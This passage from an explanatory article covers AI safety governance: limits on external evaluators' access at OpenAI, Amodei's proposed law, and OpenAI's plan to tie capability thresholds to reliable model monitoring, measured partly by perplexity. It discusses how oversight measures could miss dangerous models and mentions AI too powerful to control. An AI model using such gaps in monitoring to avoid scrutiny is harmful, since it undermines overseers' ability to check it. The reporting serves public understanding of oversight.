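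OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its report, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect the report. It can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

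Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such programmes yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to give them more access over time.

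The restriction on conversations seems the most damaging, because employees can point out questions that an evaluator might miss when working only from documents and models. Staff may be less willing to do so if the company learns of the contact beforehand.

### Proposals for a binding duty

On 30 November 2026, both companies proposed stronger rules for the whole industry. Amodei's outline for a law included mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests, and government power to block models judged unsafe. It also included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Several of these rules would apply before release, when a company's own policy is currently the main restraint in the United States.

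OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first would focus on whether they can monitor a model reliably. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit.

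Perplexity is easy to measure, but it misses much of what elicitation brings out. InfoCom reported in December that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that it doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and that values are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published figures also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A threshold based mainly on perplexity might not catch a model that became dangerous through a better scaffold or more computing time.

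Critics told Common Dreams that Amodei's plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. OpenAI's proposal left open how anyone would enforce its limits and what role governments would have. No law has settled those questions yet. For now, if a developer fails to show that its model is safe, a European regulator can withdraw the model, while in the United States the main constraints are the developer's own promises, fines for breaking disclosure rules and the risk of a lawsuit.
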